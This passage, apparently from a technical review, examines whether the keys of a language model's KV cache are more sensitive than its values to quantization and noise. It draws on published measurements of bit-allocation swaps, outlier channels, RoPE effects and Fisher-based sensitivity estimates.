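When half the cache was kept, changing the treatment of the keys recovered most of the lost accuracy in two of the three models. When 30 percent was kept, the same change greatly improved Mistral-7B's accuracy but severely reduced that of the larger Mistral model. Some of the keys' apparent fragility therefore came from a poor match between the keys and one method of rebuilding them. Which method works better depends on the model and on how much of the cache remains.

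### Evidence from other models

Both noise experiments that separate keys from values used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small by current standards and may not be typical. The evidence from other model families is less direct.

In the nearest equivalent experiment, Lu and colleagues simulated storing only the keys or only the values of Ouro in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. FP8 rounding errors are roughly proportional to each number, so keys and values receive similar relative errors, and a few large coordinates do not enlarge the errors in the others. Rounding the keys caused 94 percent of the damage, about 16 times as much as rounding the values. Keys were also more easily damaged in Qwen2.5, but by a much larger factor, 900. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Gupta and Li gave every coordinate in a layer the same level of noise. A later test on the larger Ouro-2.6B found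 the same split between keys and values.

Deng and colleagues tested seven models with 6 to 36 layers (GPT-2, three Pythia models and three sizes of Qwen2.5), replacing every key with its nearest match from other passages. No model answered more than 0.8 percent of 120 questions correctly. The smallest Pythia model's result is uninformative because it answered only 2.5 percent correctly with its own cache. The results for the other six show that wrong keys ruin accuracy across a range of models, but the test did not include wrong values for comparison.

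Noise in the whole cache harms a wider range of models. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines chips that store numbers as electrical conductances and compute with them in place, which saves energy but introduces errors. The researchers modelled the noise on measurements from hundreds of chips and applied it to nine models from the Qwen3, Llama, DeepSeek, OLMo and OLMoE families. Average perplexity rose from 11.06 to 33.91. In Qwen3-8B the noise flattened the attention pattern, which the researchers attribute to damaged keys, whose scores no longer stand out from one another.

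They did not damage keys and values separately, so that attribution remains untested. Their clearest result came from precisely storing the first eight tokens and the latest 120, which made up about 5 percent of the cache in their tests. This lowered average perplexity to 11.95, removing about 96 percent of the increase. Models attend heavily to these tokens, and a token's attention weight multiplies the effect of errors in both its key and its value.

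Qwen2.5 may have unusually sensitive keys. In Gupta and Li's rounding tests, moving bits from values to keys helped Qwen2.5 a lot but made almost no difference in Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

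## What the spectra and outlier channels of keys show

The amount of error in keys depends partly on their size and on whether a few coordinates account for most of that size. Several groups have measured both.

### The size and shape of a cache

The keys of one head form a matrix K, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. The Frobenius norm ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and measures the total size of the keys. The singular values describe how that size is spread over directions. The largest, σ_1, is the length of Ku for the unit vector u that K stretches most. The next, σ_2, is the greatest length of Kv for any unit vector v at right angles to u, and so on. The squares of the singular values add up to ‖K‖_F².

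The spectral norm, σ_1, limits the scores a head can produce, because the entries of Kq are the query's dot products with the keys, and ‖Kq‖ is at most σ_1‖q‖.

In the worked example, the keys were (2, 0, 1, 0), (1.5, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). Their squared entries add up to 12.25, so the Frobenius norm is 3.5, and the singular values are about 2.69, 2 and 1. For the query (4, 0, 0, 0), Kq is (8, 6, 0), which has length 10. This is just under the limit of 10.8, the largest singular value times the query's length (2.69 × 4). The value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) have two singular values of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 1.41.

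If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the rows are nearly multiples of a single vector. If the singular values are similar, the rows point in many different directions.

### Larger keys and larger rounding errors

*Quantize What Counts* reports that the spectral norm of the cached keys in Llama 3.3-70B exceeded that of the values in every layer. The gap persists beyond the largest singular value. In the paper's plots of eight layers, which start at the fifth-largest singular value, the spectra extend to between 25 and 200 for keys but only to between 0.3 and 10 for values.

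They then rounded both caches and measured the mean squared error per number. The table gives some of their results on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

| Model | Keys, 2 bits | Values, 2 bits | Ratio | Keys, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.85 | 0.13 | 38 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.88 | 0.11 | 44 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.72 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 | 5.93 | 0.66 | 9 | 0.29 |
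| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.18 | 1.27 | 4 | 0.22 |

The key errors are about the same in all five models, so the ratio varies mainly because some models have larger value errors. In the two Llama models, 4-bit keys still have a larger error than 2-bit values. In the other three, the 2-bit values have the larger error, and in Qwen2.5-14B it is nearly six times that of the 4-bit keys.

The version published in July 2026 builds two theorems on this gap. The first, as *Quantize What Counts* states it, concerns the learned matrices that produce keys and values:

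E‖W_K‖_F > E‖W_V‖_F

where E stands for the expected value. The second concerns storage. If b_K and b_V are the bits per number for keys and values, and b_K is the larger, then

E‖K‖_F² > E‖V‖_F² implies Acc(b_K, b_V) > Acc(b_V, b_K)

where Acc is the model's accuracy. In words, if the keys have the larger norm, giving them the extra bits beats giving the extra bits to the values.

In the proof of the first theorem, W_K and W_V start out random and equally large. The gradient for W_K has the query matrix as a factor, and since that matrix grows during training, W_K is supposed to outgrow W_V. The argument is incomplete because the gradient for W_V also has a matrix factor, the output matrix W_O, and the gradient for W_K contains the derivative of the softmax, which can fall close to zero once attention has settled. The measurements are better evidence than the proof. W_K had the larger Frobenius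 norm in almost every layer of four Llama 3 models, and *Quantize What Counts* reports the same pattern for Mistral models.

A larger W_K does not guarantee larger keys either. The keys are the product of W_K and the residual stream, and the directions in which W_K is large may be ones the stream rarely takes. A larger W_K does imply larger keys if the stream varies equally in all directions, as the proof of the first theorem assumes. For real models, the evidence comes from the measured spectra of the caches.

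The second theorem relies on the fact that, for a quantizer with evenly spaced levels, the expected squared error of a matrix M stored in b bits is proportional to ‖M‖_F² 2^(−2b). An extra bit therefore reduces the error more for the matrix with the larger norm. The errors in the table are consistent with this. In Llama-3.2-1B, 4-bit keys and 2-bit values have a combined error of 0.35, compared with 4.86 for the reverse allocation. In Qwen2.5-14B, the totals are 1.49 and 5.22. But the theorem is about accuracy, so its proof must also assume that a unit of squared error in the keys is at least as harmful as a unit in the values.

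### Why a larger norm does not mean greater sensitivity

A thought experiment, based on the formulas rather than a published result, shows that this step can fail. Multiplying W_K by 10 and dividing W_Q by 10 makes every key ten times as long and every query a tenth as long, so every score stays the same and the model behaves exactly as before. In the worked example, the Frobenius norm of the keys rises from 3.5 to 35, and the squared error from rounding them rises a hundredfold. The damage does not change, because the query that multiplies the larger error is a tenth as long.

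The same rescaling works for W_V and W_O. Two models that behave identically can therefore have any ratio of key norm to value norm, and rounding to a given number of bits does the same harm in both if the quantizer fits its scale to the data. The key norm alone therefore cannot explain why keys need more bits. An explanation has to rest on quantities that rescaling leaves unchanged, such as the error relative to the key's length and the product of the query and key lengths.

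The norm gap shows that keys receive larger absolute errors than values at the same number of bits, but the results for Ouro showed that larger errors are not the same as greater sensitivity.

### Outlier channels

The Frobenius norm also does not show how unevenly a key's size is spread over its coordinates. In *KIVI*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) plotted the key and value caches of Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B. A few fixed coordinates of the keys, called outlier channels, were very large across tokens. The values showed no such pattern.

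Outlier channels matter because numbers quantized as a group share a scale. A simple quantizer rounds each number to the nearest of several evenly spaced levels between the group's smallest and largest values. With 2 bits there are four levels. Per-token quantization groups the coordinates of one token, and per-channel quantization groups the same coordinate across tokens. The table shows both methods applied to three invented keys whose first coordinate is an outlier channel.

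| Token | Key | Rounded per token | Rounded per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 1, 0, −1) | (20, −1, −1, −1) | (20.33, 1, 0.33, −1) |
| 2 | (21, −1, 1, 0) | (21, −1, −1, −1) | (21, −1, 1, 0.33) |
| 3 | (19, 0, −1, 1) | (19, −1, −1, −1) | (19, 0.33, −1, 1) |

Rounding per token stretches the four levels over a range of at least 20, so the three ordinary coordinates all round to −1. The total squared error is 15, compared with 0.44 for rounding per channel. A head with the query (0, 4, 0, 0) gives the unrounded keys weights of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. After per-token rounding, the scores are equal, so each token gets a third of the attention. After per-channel rounding, the weights are 0.78, 0.01 and 0.21.

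Liu and colleagues measured the effect in Llama-2-13B. The table gives the relative errors they found in the stored vectors and in what attention computes from them, averaged over all layers and heads. The last column gives the error in the attention weights (which *KIVI* calls attention scores) for keys, and in the head's output for values.

| What they rounded | Error in the stored vectors | Error after attention |
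|---|---|---|
| Keys, per token | 13.67 | 47.00 |
| Keys, per channel | 4.55 | 9.60 |
| Values, per token | 4.57 | 3.55 |
| Values, per channel | 3.73 | 49.89 |

Per-token rounding of the keys produced almost five times the attention error of per-channel rounding. Keys rounded per channel had about the same relative error as the stored values, 4.55 against 4.57. Much of the extra error in the keys therefore comes from a poor match between their outlier channels and the quantizer.

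Per-channel rounding left a slightly smaller error in the stored values than per-token rounding, but the output error was 14 times as large. Liu and colleagues explain this by the sparsity of attention. A head attends mostly to a few tokens, and per-token rounding prevents other tokens from increasing the error in those few. Per-channel rounding makes tokens share a scale, so one token with large values coarsens the rounding steps for the rest, including those the head attends to.

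On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, Llama-2-13B scored 66.4 with its full cache. Rounding the cache to 2 bits lowered the score to 52.9 when both keys and values were rounded per token. Rounding the keys per channel instead raised it to 63.5, recovering 10.6 of the 13.5 lost points. Rounding the values per channel brought the score below 3, however the keys were grouped. Which half of the cache seems more fragile therefore depends on the grouping, with keys seeming more fragile when everything is rounded per token and values when everything is rounded per channel.

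Rotating the vectors before rounding also reduces outliers, because it spreads a large coordinate over many others. *Quantize What Counts* tested this with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values. Rotating only the keys brought results close to those with 4 bits for both, and rotating the values as well added little. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the outliers are in the keys.

### What RoPE adds

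RoPE makes some outliers harder to round because it makes a nearly constant value oscillate. Suppose a pair of key coordinates is about (20, 0) for every token before rotation, and RoPE rotates it by one radian per token. The first coordinate is then 20, 10.8, −8.3 and −19.8 over four tokens. Without rotation, a shared scale could cover a narrow range around 20, but now it must cover a range nearly 40 wide. In the pairs that rotate most slowly, the coordinate hardly changes over a short text.

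Cheong, Son and Yoo (2026), in *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression*, measured the effect in Llama-3.1-8B using vector quantization, which replaces a group of coordinates with the nearest entry in a learned list. In all 32 layers, rounding the keys before the rotation gave a smaller error than rounding them afterwards, and the total error was 35 percent lower.

That saving is modest compared with the gaps in the earlier table, where the key error was 4 to 44 times the value error. It also doesn't determine how well a method works. Cheong and colleagues compared several methods at about 1.25 bits per number on finding a planted item in a text of 64,000 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older method that rounds keys before rotation scored 6.3 percent, and one that rounds them after rotation scored 82.2 percent. Their own method, which rounds before rotation, scored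 93.2 percent.

### Uneven sensitivity

The coordinates of a key differ both in size and in how much an error in them affects the loss. Cheong and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of each key and value coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B from the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to it. They divided the standard deviation of these sensitivities within a head by their mean. This ratio, averaged over layers, was 0.841 for keys and 0.176 for values.

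The gradient formulas suggest why. With u as the gradient of the loss at the head's output, the derivation in Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *KVSlimmer*, gives

∂L/∂k_j = (p_j/√d) [u·(v_j − o)] q

while the gradient for a value is p_j u. For a single query, the key gradient always points along that query, so a coordinate is sensitive to the extent that the query is large there. Cheong and colleagues found that query sizes vary widely from one coordinate to the next. The value gradient has no such factor.

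These figures measure how unevenly sensitivity is spread across coordinates, not its average level, and they come from one passage of 2,048 tokens. Unevenness alone is also a weak explanation of why keys are fragile. If errors of equal size fall independently on every coordinate, the expected squared effect for keys is 1 + 0.841², or 1.71, times what it would be if sensitivity had the same mean but were perfectly even. For values the factor is 1.03. Real quantizers could widen this difference if they left the largest errors in the most sensitive coordinates.

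Correcting for sensitivity brought little benefit in practice. Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 6.24 with its full cache, 8.46 with the complete method of Cheong and colleagues, and 8.52 without the sensitivity weighting. Perplexity rose much further, to 10.17, when they stopped grouping correlated key coordinates together. The average correlation between two coordinates was 0.136 in keys and 0.067 in values, so a quantizer can exploit more structure in keys.

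### Redundant but fragile

That extra structure is puzzling, because if keys are more repetitive than values, we might expect errors in them to matter less. The repetition is clearest in models that process images. *KVCapsule* (Huang, Srikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared the keys and values of image tokens in 500 examples from a multimodal benchmark. The table gives the average cosine similarity between tokens and the number of dimensions, out of 128, needed to capture 95 percent of the variation.

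| Layer | Similarity, keys | Similarity, values | Dimensions, keys | Dimensions, values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 1 | 114 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 37 | 113 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 57 | 113 |

Huang and colleagues used this redundancy by storing the keys of only some image tokens and training a small network to rebuild the others. They compressed the values by a different method. Together, the two methods cut the stored image cache by about 60 percent and lowered scores only slightly in most tests. On MME, a test of perception and reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1,708 instead of 1,736. Some losses were larger. On LLaVABench, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 74.8 instead of 80.8.

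They nevertheless kept more of the cache in the early layers, where the keys are most alike, because errors there propagate through all the later layers. High similarity makes a missing key easy to rebuild without making the model tolerant of errors in it.

*KVSlimmer* finds the same contrast between neighbouring tokens in two text models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and traces it to the projection matrices. Let λ_i be the squared singular values of W_K, and let a_i and b_i be the components of two tokens' streams along the corresponding directions. The cosine similarity of their keys is then exactly

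Σ_i λ_i a_i b_i / (√(Σ_i λ_i a_i²) √(Σ_i λ_i b_i²))

If a few of the λ_i are far larger than the rest, the similarity depends almost entirely on those few directions. The spectra of W_Q and W_K were concentrated in this way, while the spectrum of W_V was more spread out. *KVSlimmer* concludes that this concentration makes keys alike, and that values stay distinct because the spectrum of W_V is more dispersed.

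The formula supports only part of that conclusion. Suppose λ_1 is so large that the other terms can be ignored. The similarity is then 1 if a_1 and b_1 have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. A concentrated spectrum forces keys onto a common line, but the streams determine whether they point the same way along it. For keys to be alike, their tokens' streams must also share a component in the directions that W_K amplifies.

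### A large shared component

A component shared by all keys would explain how they can be both redundant and fragile. This is an inference from these measurements and the algebra of the softmax, and none of the papers tests it directly.

Each key is a sum k_j = μ + d_j, where μ is the average key and d_j is what distinguishes token j. The softmax cancels the average, so for a given query the attention weights depend only on the differences d_j. The average still adds to the norm of the cached keys and to the similarity between them. In the three invented keys, μ is (20, 0, 0, 0) and accounts for 99.3 percent of the total squared length. Any two of these keys have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, yet with the query (0, 4, 0, 0), one receives 0.87 of the attention and another receives 0.02.

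The same noise is then a much larger fraction of a key's difference from the mean key than of the key's full length. If all keys are equally long and their differences from the mean are unrelated, an average cosine similarity of c makes each difference √(1 − c) times the key's length. The table applies this to noise of 3 percent, the level at which Gupta and Li saw predictions change, using the similarities that Huang and colleagues measured.

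| Layer | Noise relative to key differences | Noise relative to value differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 8% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.6% |

On these assumptions, equal relative noise affects keys about eight times as strongly as values in the first layer and about one and a half times as strongly in layer 20. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that destroying keys and values harmed a text model much more in its first two layers than in later ones. However, Huang and colleagues did not measure similarities in that model, and early errors also have more layers in which to spread.

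The same reasoning explains how keys can be redundant yet easily damaged by rounding. A method that rebuilds a key from similar ones can keep the shared component and most of what distinguishes the token. Rounding, however, adds a separate error to every key, and when the rounding steps are made large enough to cover the range of the shared component, they can erase the differences between keys entirely, as in the invented example.

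With RoPE, a component that all keys share before the rotation cancels only in coordinate pairs that rotate slowly enough to leave it nearly unchanged. In faster pairs, it adds an amount to each score that depends on the distance between the query and the key, and the head may use that amount to favour nearby tokens.

The direction of the noise could also weaken the effect. If the keys differ along only a few directions and the queries point along the same ones, most of a random error lies in other directions and doesn't affect the scores. The clearest test so far is in *HeadQ*, where restoring the average key before rounding greatly increased score errors in one model but hardly increased them in others. A shared component therefore probably explains much of the keys' fragility in some models but little in others.

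## Bit-allocation tests and whether the fragility is intrinsic

Engineers who compress the KV cache have to divide a limited number of bits between keys and values. They can test which benefits more from extra bits by swapping the allocation while keeping the total fixed. A K4V2 cache stores each key coordinate in 4 bits and each value coordinate in 2, and a K2V4 cache does the reverse. Both use 6 bits per pair of coordinates, so if K4V2 performs better, the extra bits helped more in the keys.

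### What a swap can show

Some elementary algebra, which is not from any of the papers, helps in reading such a result. Each extra bit cuts the squared rounding error to about a quarter. If damage grows with the square of the error, a cache with b_K bits for keys and b_V bits for values suffers a total damage of about

A_K · 4^(−b_K) + A_V · 4^(−b_V)

The constant A_K is a product of two things: the harm that a unit of squared error does in the keys, and the amount of squared error that the quantizer tends to make there. A_V is the same product for values. K4V2 then costs A_K/256 + A_V/16, and K2V4 costs A_K/16 + A_V/256, so K4V2 wins whenever A_K is larger than A_V. For a fixed total, the damage is smallest when

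b_K − b_V = ½ log₂(A_K / A_V)

If A_K is four times A_V, keys should get one bit more than values.

A swap therefore cannot show whether keys are more sensitive to error or receive more of it. Repeating the swap with a different quantizer can help, because this changes the errors but not the model's sensitivity to them.

### Results that favour keys

*More for Keys, Less for Values* (Hariri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Quantize What Counts*, reported one of the largest swap effects. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, accuracy was 75.2 percent with K4V2 and 54.7 percent with K2V4. The abstract gives these figures without naming the model. Hariri and colleagues used a standard library quantizer and added no grouping or outlier handling, so that only the bit allocation would vary. The quantizer can still bias the comparison, even though it is the same for both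 allocations. If it handles outlier channels badly, it raises A_K, which makes the swap favour keys.

Zuo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RATEQUANT*, calculated the best split instead of comparing swapped splits. They estimated how sensitive the loss is to errors in each head's keys and values from the average squared gradient over 16 short texts. They then measured each quantizer's squared error at b = 2 to 6 bits and fitted a curve αβ^(−b), where β replaces the 4 in the formula above and ranged from about 3.6 to 5.3. Using these estimates, they assigned bits one at a time, each to the keys or values of whichever head would gain most. The table shows how many more bits the keys of Qwen3-8B received than its values, at four average budgets.

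| Quantizer | 2.5 bits | 3 bits | 3.5 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| QuaRot | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| TurboQuant | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With KIVI, which rounds keys per channel and values per token, the best split at the tightest budget is 2.85 bits for keys and 2.15 for values. With QuaRot and TurboQuant, which rotate both before rounding, the best split is almost even at every budget. All three rows use the same model, so the difference must come from the quantizers. In KIVI's fitted curves, the constant α is nearly four times as large for keys as for values. Even if keys and values were equally sensitive, those curves would give a best split of 2.86 and 2.14 bits, almost exactly the published result.

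At an average of 4 bits, allocation based on the same curves would still give keys about 0.6 bits more than values, but the published gap is only 0.24 bits. The algorithm gives every head at least 3 bits at that budget, which leaves fewer bits to reallocate and may explain the narrower gap.

The even splits for QuaRot and TurboQuant are weaker evidence than they look. The fitted TurboQuant curve gives an error of about 0.118 at 2 bits, almost exactly the error for numbers with a variance of 1, so the curves appear to describe rescaled vectors. If Qwen3-8B's keys are larger than its values, as they were in the models Hariri and colleagues measured, the calculation leaves out that difference and gives keys too few bits.

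With KIVI at 2.5 bits, the allocation had a large effect on perplexity. Uniform allocation gave a perplexity of 49.3, compared with 9.5 for a full-precision cache. Storing all keys in 3 bits and all values in 2 lowered it to 31.1, and the full method lowered it to 14.9. Zuo and colleagues report no test with 2-bit keys and 3-bit values, so the improvement does not show that the reverse split would have been worse. At 4 bits, uniform allocation already reached 9.65, which left little room for improvement.

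### The same swap with a different quantizer

*Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* directly tests whether the quantizer determines the outcome of a swap. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes a few tokens and a larger target model checks them, accepting tokens until the first one that differs from its own prediction. Gupta and Li quantized only the draft model's cache, so the share of proposed tokens that the target accepts measures how well the draft model works with rounded keys and values.

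They compared K8V4 with K4V8 in six pairs of models, using two quantizers. The first rounds keys per token, and the second rounds them per channel, as KIVI does, in groups of 32 tokens. The table gives acceptance with K8V4 minus acceptance with K4V8, in percentage points. A positive number means the extra bits helped more in the keys than in the values.

| Target and draft model | Keys rounded per token | Keys rounded per channel |
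|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B / 1.5B | +31.18 | +0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B / 3B | +12.51 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B / 4B | +10.91 | −0.58 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B / 360M | +9.69 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / 3.2 3B | +1.13 | −0.44 |
| OLMo 2 7B / 1B | −0.19 | −0.80 |
| Average | +10.87 | −0.25 |

With per-token rounding, the Qwen and SmolLM2 pairs clearly did better with more key bits. The Llama and OLMo pairs showed no clear difference, since their 95 percent confidence intervals included zero. With per-channel keys, every gap was below one point and every interval included zero. The attention formula is the same in all six pairs, so it cannot by itself explain why one pair has a gap of 31 points and another has none.

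The two columns differ in more than the key quantizer. The per-channel tests also used a different quantizer for values, kept the latest 128 keys unrounded and ran on different prompts. Gupta and Li therefore ran a test on the smaller Qwen2.5 pair, changing only the key quantizer and using the same 192 prompts.

| Swap | Keys rounded per token | Keys rounded per channel |
|---|---|---|
| K8V4 minus K4V8 | +28.70 | −0.33 |
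| K4V2 minus K2V4 | +15.05 | −3.66 |

The preferred split reversed in the swap between 4 and 2 bits, and neither confidence interval in that row included zero. This swap is more informative than the one between 8 and 4 bits, because 4-bit rounding with per-channel keys does little harm to either half of the cache. Across the six pairs, storing both halves in 4 bits lowered average acceptance only from 57.93 to 57.14 percent, so K8V4 and K4V8 could hardly have differed much. Two-bit rounding does enough damage to show which half benefits more from extra bits, and with per-channel keys Qwen2.5 did better when the values got them.

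Even the controlled test changes both how the key quantizer groups numbers and where it places its levels. The per-token version centres its levels on zero, while the per-channel version fits them between the smallest and largest number in the group. This placement matters for an outlier channel whose values stay far from zero. Suppose its values for three tokens are 20, 21 and 19. A 4-bit grid centred on zero and scaled to 21 has levels 3 apart, so it rounds them to 21, 21 and 18. A 4-bit grid from 19 to 21 has levels 0.13 apart. Zuo and colleagues' version of KIVI centres the key levels on zero, which may be why it needed extra key bits even though it rounds keys per channel.

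Per-channel rounding also takes more storage than the labels indicate. Each group of 32 key numbers needs its own scale and starting point, which add 1 bit per key coordinate, compared with 0.25 bits per value coordinate. A test with larger groups suggests that this overhead does not explain why the keys no longer need extra bits. With 128 tokens per group, the overhead is 0.25 bits for both keys and values, and K2V4 was still 1.87 points ahead of K4V2, although the interval for that difference included zero.

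### Where an advantage for keys remains

Acceptance measures ordinary text prediction, which may not depend much on finding one exact token far back. Gupta and Li also gave the draft models a retrieval task. Each 16,384-token prompt contained 16 records hidden in filler text, and each record had a tag and a six-digit code. The model had to pick the code for one tag, and each of the 15 wrong codes differed from the right one in a single digit. Random guessing would get about 12 of the 192 examples right.

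| Draft model | Key rounding | Full precision | K4V2 | K2V4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | per token | 186 | 166 | 10 | 81.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | per channel | 186 | 189 | 158 | 16.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | per channel | not given | 185 | 183 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | per channel | 191 | 192 | 192 | 0.00 |

With 2-bit keys rounded per token, Qwen2.5 did no better than guessing. Per-channel rounding recovered most of the loss but left a gap of 16 points. In the acceptance test, extra value bits had helped the same model with per-channel keys more than extra key bits did.

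The difference between tasks is plausible if key errors matter most when the margin is small. The records are nearly identical apart from their tags and codes, so a head that retrieves one of them must distinguish 16 similar keys, and a modest score error can put the wrong one first. Gupta and Li did not measure margins, so this explanation is an inference. Their results for Llama and Qwen3 also show that the effect is not universal, although both models scored so close to perfect that the task could hardly have detected a small effect.

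A more natural test showed the same pattern. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to identify which of 30 Wikipedia paragraphs matched a summary. K4V2 did as well as the unrounded cache, and K2V4 did 3.24 points worse. However, the whole loss came from Qwen2.5, and with only 72 examples per model, its confidence interval ran from 9.72 points to zero.

### Spreading the key bits unevenly

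Besides choosing better groups, one can reduce the harm from rounding keys by giving more bits to the coordinates that matter most. *Block-GTQ* (Liang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) did this while keeping the average number of key bits fixed.

Block-GTQ allocates bits among the pairs of coordinates that RoPE rotates together. A query and a key with 128 coordinates have 64 pairs, and their dot product is the sum of the contributions from each pair. Rotation doesn't change the length of an error, so an error e in one pair of the key can change the dot product by at most ‖q‖·‖e‖, where q is the query's part in that pair. Block-GTQ gives every pair a score s, the average of its mean squared query length and mean squared key length on sample text. It then assigns bits one at a time to the pair with the largest s·4^(−b), where b is the number of bits per coordinate the pair already has. Each new bit divides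 this value by four, so a pair with 64 times the score of another tends to end up with three more bits per coordinate.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues used the same quantizer with the same number of bits for every key coordinate. They tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first reducing the values from 3 bits to 2 and then the keys. The needle tasks ask the model to find planted facts in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and LongBench covers 16 long-document tasks.

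| Test | Key bits | K3V3 | K3V2 | K2V2 | Lost with the value bit | Lost with the key bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle tasks | even | 97.73 | 95.68 | 70.62 | 2.05 | 25.06 |
| Needle tasks | uneven | 98.40 | 96.80 | 97.36 | 1.60 | −0.56 |
| LongBench | even | 47.37 | 46.54 | 33.67 | 0.83 | 12.87 |
| LongBench | uneven | 48.56 | 47.89 | 44.89 | 0.67 | 3.00 |

When keys had the same number of bits everywhere, removing one bit lowered scores on the needle tasks by 25 points. With an uneven allocation, removing one bit on average did not lower them, even though the cache stored as many key bits as with the even allocation. On LongBench, the uneven allocation reduced the loss by about three-quarters, but it was still more than four times the loss from removing a value bit.

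The perfect retention on the needle tasks was partly luck. Liang and colleagues calibrated the allocation on 2,048 tokens of text, which gave the best K2V2 result of the six lengths they tried. The other five scored between 93.3 and 95.8 percent, 1.0 to 3.5 points below the K3V2 score. The uneven allocation therefore removes most of the harm from cutting a key bit, but probably not all.

Liang and colleagues point out that these are also not equal-budget swaps. They removed one bit from the values in a K3V3 cache and one bit from the keys in a K3V2 cache, but never tested K2V3. The second cut might have hurt more simply because the model had already lost some precision.

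Gupta and Li's swap between K8V4 and K4V8 showed no clear preference for key bits in the Llama family, but it never took keys below 4 bits. This may explain why their result differs from the other results for Llama. At 4 bits, Llama's keys may be precise enough even with crude rounding, while at 2 bits the layout becomes important. When Gupta and Li did store Llama's keys in 2 bits, they rounded per channel, and the model still retrieved 183 of 192 codes.

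Liang and colleagues also measured how much 3-bit keys change the query-key dot products. With even bit allocation, the average absolute error across layers was 3.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, 5.8 in Qwen3-8B, 6.4 in Qwen2.5-3B and 11.4 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. Uneven allocation reduced the reasoning model's error to 2.4. If these are dot products before division by √d, as in the paper's formulas, that model's average score error fell from about 1.0 to about 0.2. Part of each error may shift all scores equally, which does no harm. Still, the same number of key bits produced larger score errors in the Qwen models than in Llama, which fits the pattern in Gupta and Li's per-token results.

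With 3-bit keys and 2-bit values, the reasoning model solved no competition maths problems under even bit allocation. Under uneven allocation with the same average precision, it scored 49.6 percent on the 2024 set, compared with 54.2 percent with an unrounded cache. The apparent fragility of its keys therefore depended on how the bits were allocated.

### Sensitivity and error size measured separately

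Lu and colleagues separated the two factors that a swap combines, in the looped model Ouro-1.4B. Their measure of sensitivity is diagonal Fisher mass. For a single stored number, Fisher information measures how strongly the model's next-token probabilities react to a slight change in that number. If it is F and the rounding error is Δ, the estimated damage is

½ F Δ²

To estimate F, Lu and colleagues drew eight tokens at each position from the model's own prediction. They computed how quickly each token's log-probability changes with the stored number, squared the rates and averaged them. "Diagonal" means that they added up the estimates for separate numbers and ignored how two errors can reinforce or cancel each other. "Mass" is the sum of F over a group of numbers.

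Values held 94 percent of this mass in Ouro, so they would account for about that share of the expected harm if every stored number received an independent error of the same small size. They had 12 to 26 times the mass of the keys in each of the model's four passes. Their share was 95.7 percent on a separate set of harder maths problems.

With 4-bit rounding, however, keys caused 89 percent of the measured damage. They did about 8 times as much damage as values despite having about one-seventeenth of the sensitivity, so their squared errors must have been roughly 130 times as large, and the errors themselves 11 or 12 times as large. The formula for the best split gives keys about 1.5 bits more than values when the damage ratio at equal bits is 8.

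Shrinking the keys and enlarging the queries to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged but makes it more sensitive to each unit of error in the keys. If Ouro's keys were 11.5 times shorter and its queries 11.5 times longer, the same absolute error in a key would do about 130 times as much damage, and the keys' share of the total sensitivity would rise from 6 to 89 percent. The values' 94 percent share therefore describes Ouro's stored numbers correctly, but it doesn't show that values are intrinsically more fragile or that keys suffer only from bad rounding.

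### When errors stop being small

All these estimates assume that damage grows with the square of the error. Lu and colleagues tested this assumption on 21 ways of storing Ouro's cache. For 19 of them, the measured damage on a typical sequence was 1.02 to 1.32 times the diagonal estimate. For the other two, which both used 2-bit storage, it was about twice the estimate.

Totals over all sequences were much less predictable, because a few sequences dominated them. For these totals, Lu and colleagues used a more exact small-error estimate that includes the interactions between errors. In one sequence, the estimate was 11.5 times the measured damage, and nearly all of the estimate came from a single position where the model gave its top choice a probability of 0.9998. The estimate was correct for tiny errors, but the response inside the network levelled off long before the errors reached their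 actual size. With one form of 2-bit storage, the total damage was instead 1.87 times the estimate. Small-error formulas can therefore overstate or understate the effect of coarse rounding.

Route flips are a likely reason for understatement when the errors are in keys, because losing one more bit can push the score errors of many heads past their margins at once. Value errors have no such threshold within a head.

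The needle results for Llama show the kind of jump that flips would cause. With evenly allocated bits, K3V3 scored 97.7 percent, only 1.8 points below the unrounded cache. Zuo and colleagues found that TurboQuant's squared error grows about 3.6-fold with each bit removed, and Liang and colleagues used a version of the same quantizer. Even if the keys had caused the whole 1.8-point loss, a loss proportional to squared error would have lowered accuracy by only about another 5 points when the keys went from 3 bits to 2. Accuracy actually fell by 25 points. This does not prove that attention flipped, because each answer is scored as right or wrong, which can also produce a jump. Liang and colleagues did find that uneven allocation kept more of the ten most-attended tokens in place, on average across ten models.

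### Which claims survive

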